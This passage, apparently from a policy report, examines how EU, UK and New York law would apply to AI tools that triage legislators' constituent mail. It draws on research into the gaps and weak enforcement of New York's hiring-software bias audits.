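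Published records, such as the Foreign Office's record of its triage tool, help outsiders ask better questions, but they depend on offices reporting honestly and completely. New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesman told the outlet that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that total doesn't show how many were left out.

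### What European and British law reaches

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses on its high-risk list. The list includes tools that assess eligibility for public benefits, help examine visa applications, prioritize emergency calls, or are meant to influence how people vote. It doesn't include tools that sort a legislator's mail. A program that ranks a letter about a lost visa file last doesn't decide the visa application, though the delay might harm the applicant as much as a refusal would.

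The entry on emergency calls is the closest model. It covers tools that set the order in which people get attention, but not what they are entitled to. Lawmakers could describe casework triage in much the same way, although most letters are far less urgent than a call for an ambulance.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires government departments to consider how their work affects different groups, but its list of public authorities doesn't name individual MPs. The Act also forbids discrimination by anyone providing a service to the public. Casework looks like such a service, but it's unclear whether a court would agree. If it did, the ban on indirect discrimination would be especially relevant, because it covers rules that apply to everyone but put one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, such as an instruction to rank every visa problem below every benefit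 problem.

Data protection law applies more clearly, because each MP is legally responsible for the personal data their office uses. A constituent can ask for a copy of their data, which would probably include a priority score if the office had kept one. The law also provides safeguards, including human review, for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An MP could argue that these don't apply because staff decide whom to answer, but that would be a weak defence if nobody had opened the letter. To show discrimination, the constituent would need to compare their score with the scores of similar letters from other people.

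### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software used in hiring and promotion, is the closest thing to a legal requirement for the tests in this field. Since July 2023, employers using such software have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and sex that the tool selects, or that scores above the median, and divides it by the highest group's share. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

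Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions such as a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, and the law could cover only one of two employers that use identical software. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that is exempt.

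A law for legislators' mail with the same definition would have the same loophole, because nearly every office could truthfully say that staff make the final decision. A better definition would cover any tool that ranks or dismisses messages, regardless of how much staff rely on it.

The existing audits have serious gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116, many of them bundled in 44 reports. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, the usual warning line. But 70 percent of the ratios could have been below it if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, a deliberately extreme assumption. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the rest, the figure was 28 percent.

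The law allows hiring audits to use test data when there isn't enough past data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, which can include few or none of their own applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that official guidance doesn't distinguish between a ratio for all jobs combined and a ratio for each position. Combined figures could also hide gaps in how legislators' offices read mail. If one office reads 60 percent of group A's letters and 40 percent of group B's, and another office of the same size does the reverse, the pooled figures show no gap.

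Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review in which the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city agency responsible checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency depended on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

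None of this evidence shows whether the law has reduced discrimination, and *Null Compliance* argues that the law's design makes that impossible to know. Employers also have a reason to stay quiet, since a published audit could help someone sue them. Legislators would worry instead that an opponent could use an audit in a campaign advertisement.

New York's method would work even less well for mail because offices don't know most senders' race, a problem that testing with paired letters avoids. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place, and that old versions stay available. A legislature could go further by running the tests itself before buying a tool, setting the largest gap it will accept, and repeating the tests with each office's settings.
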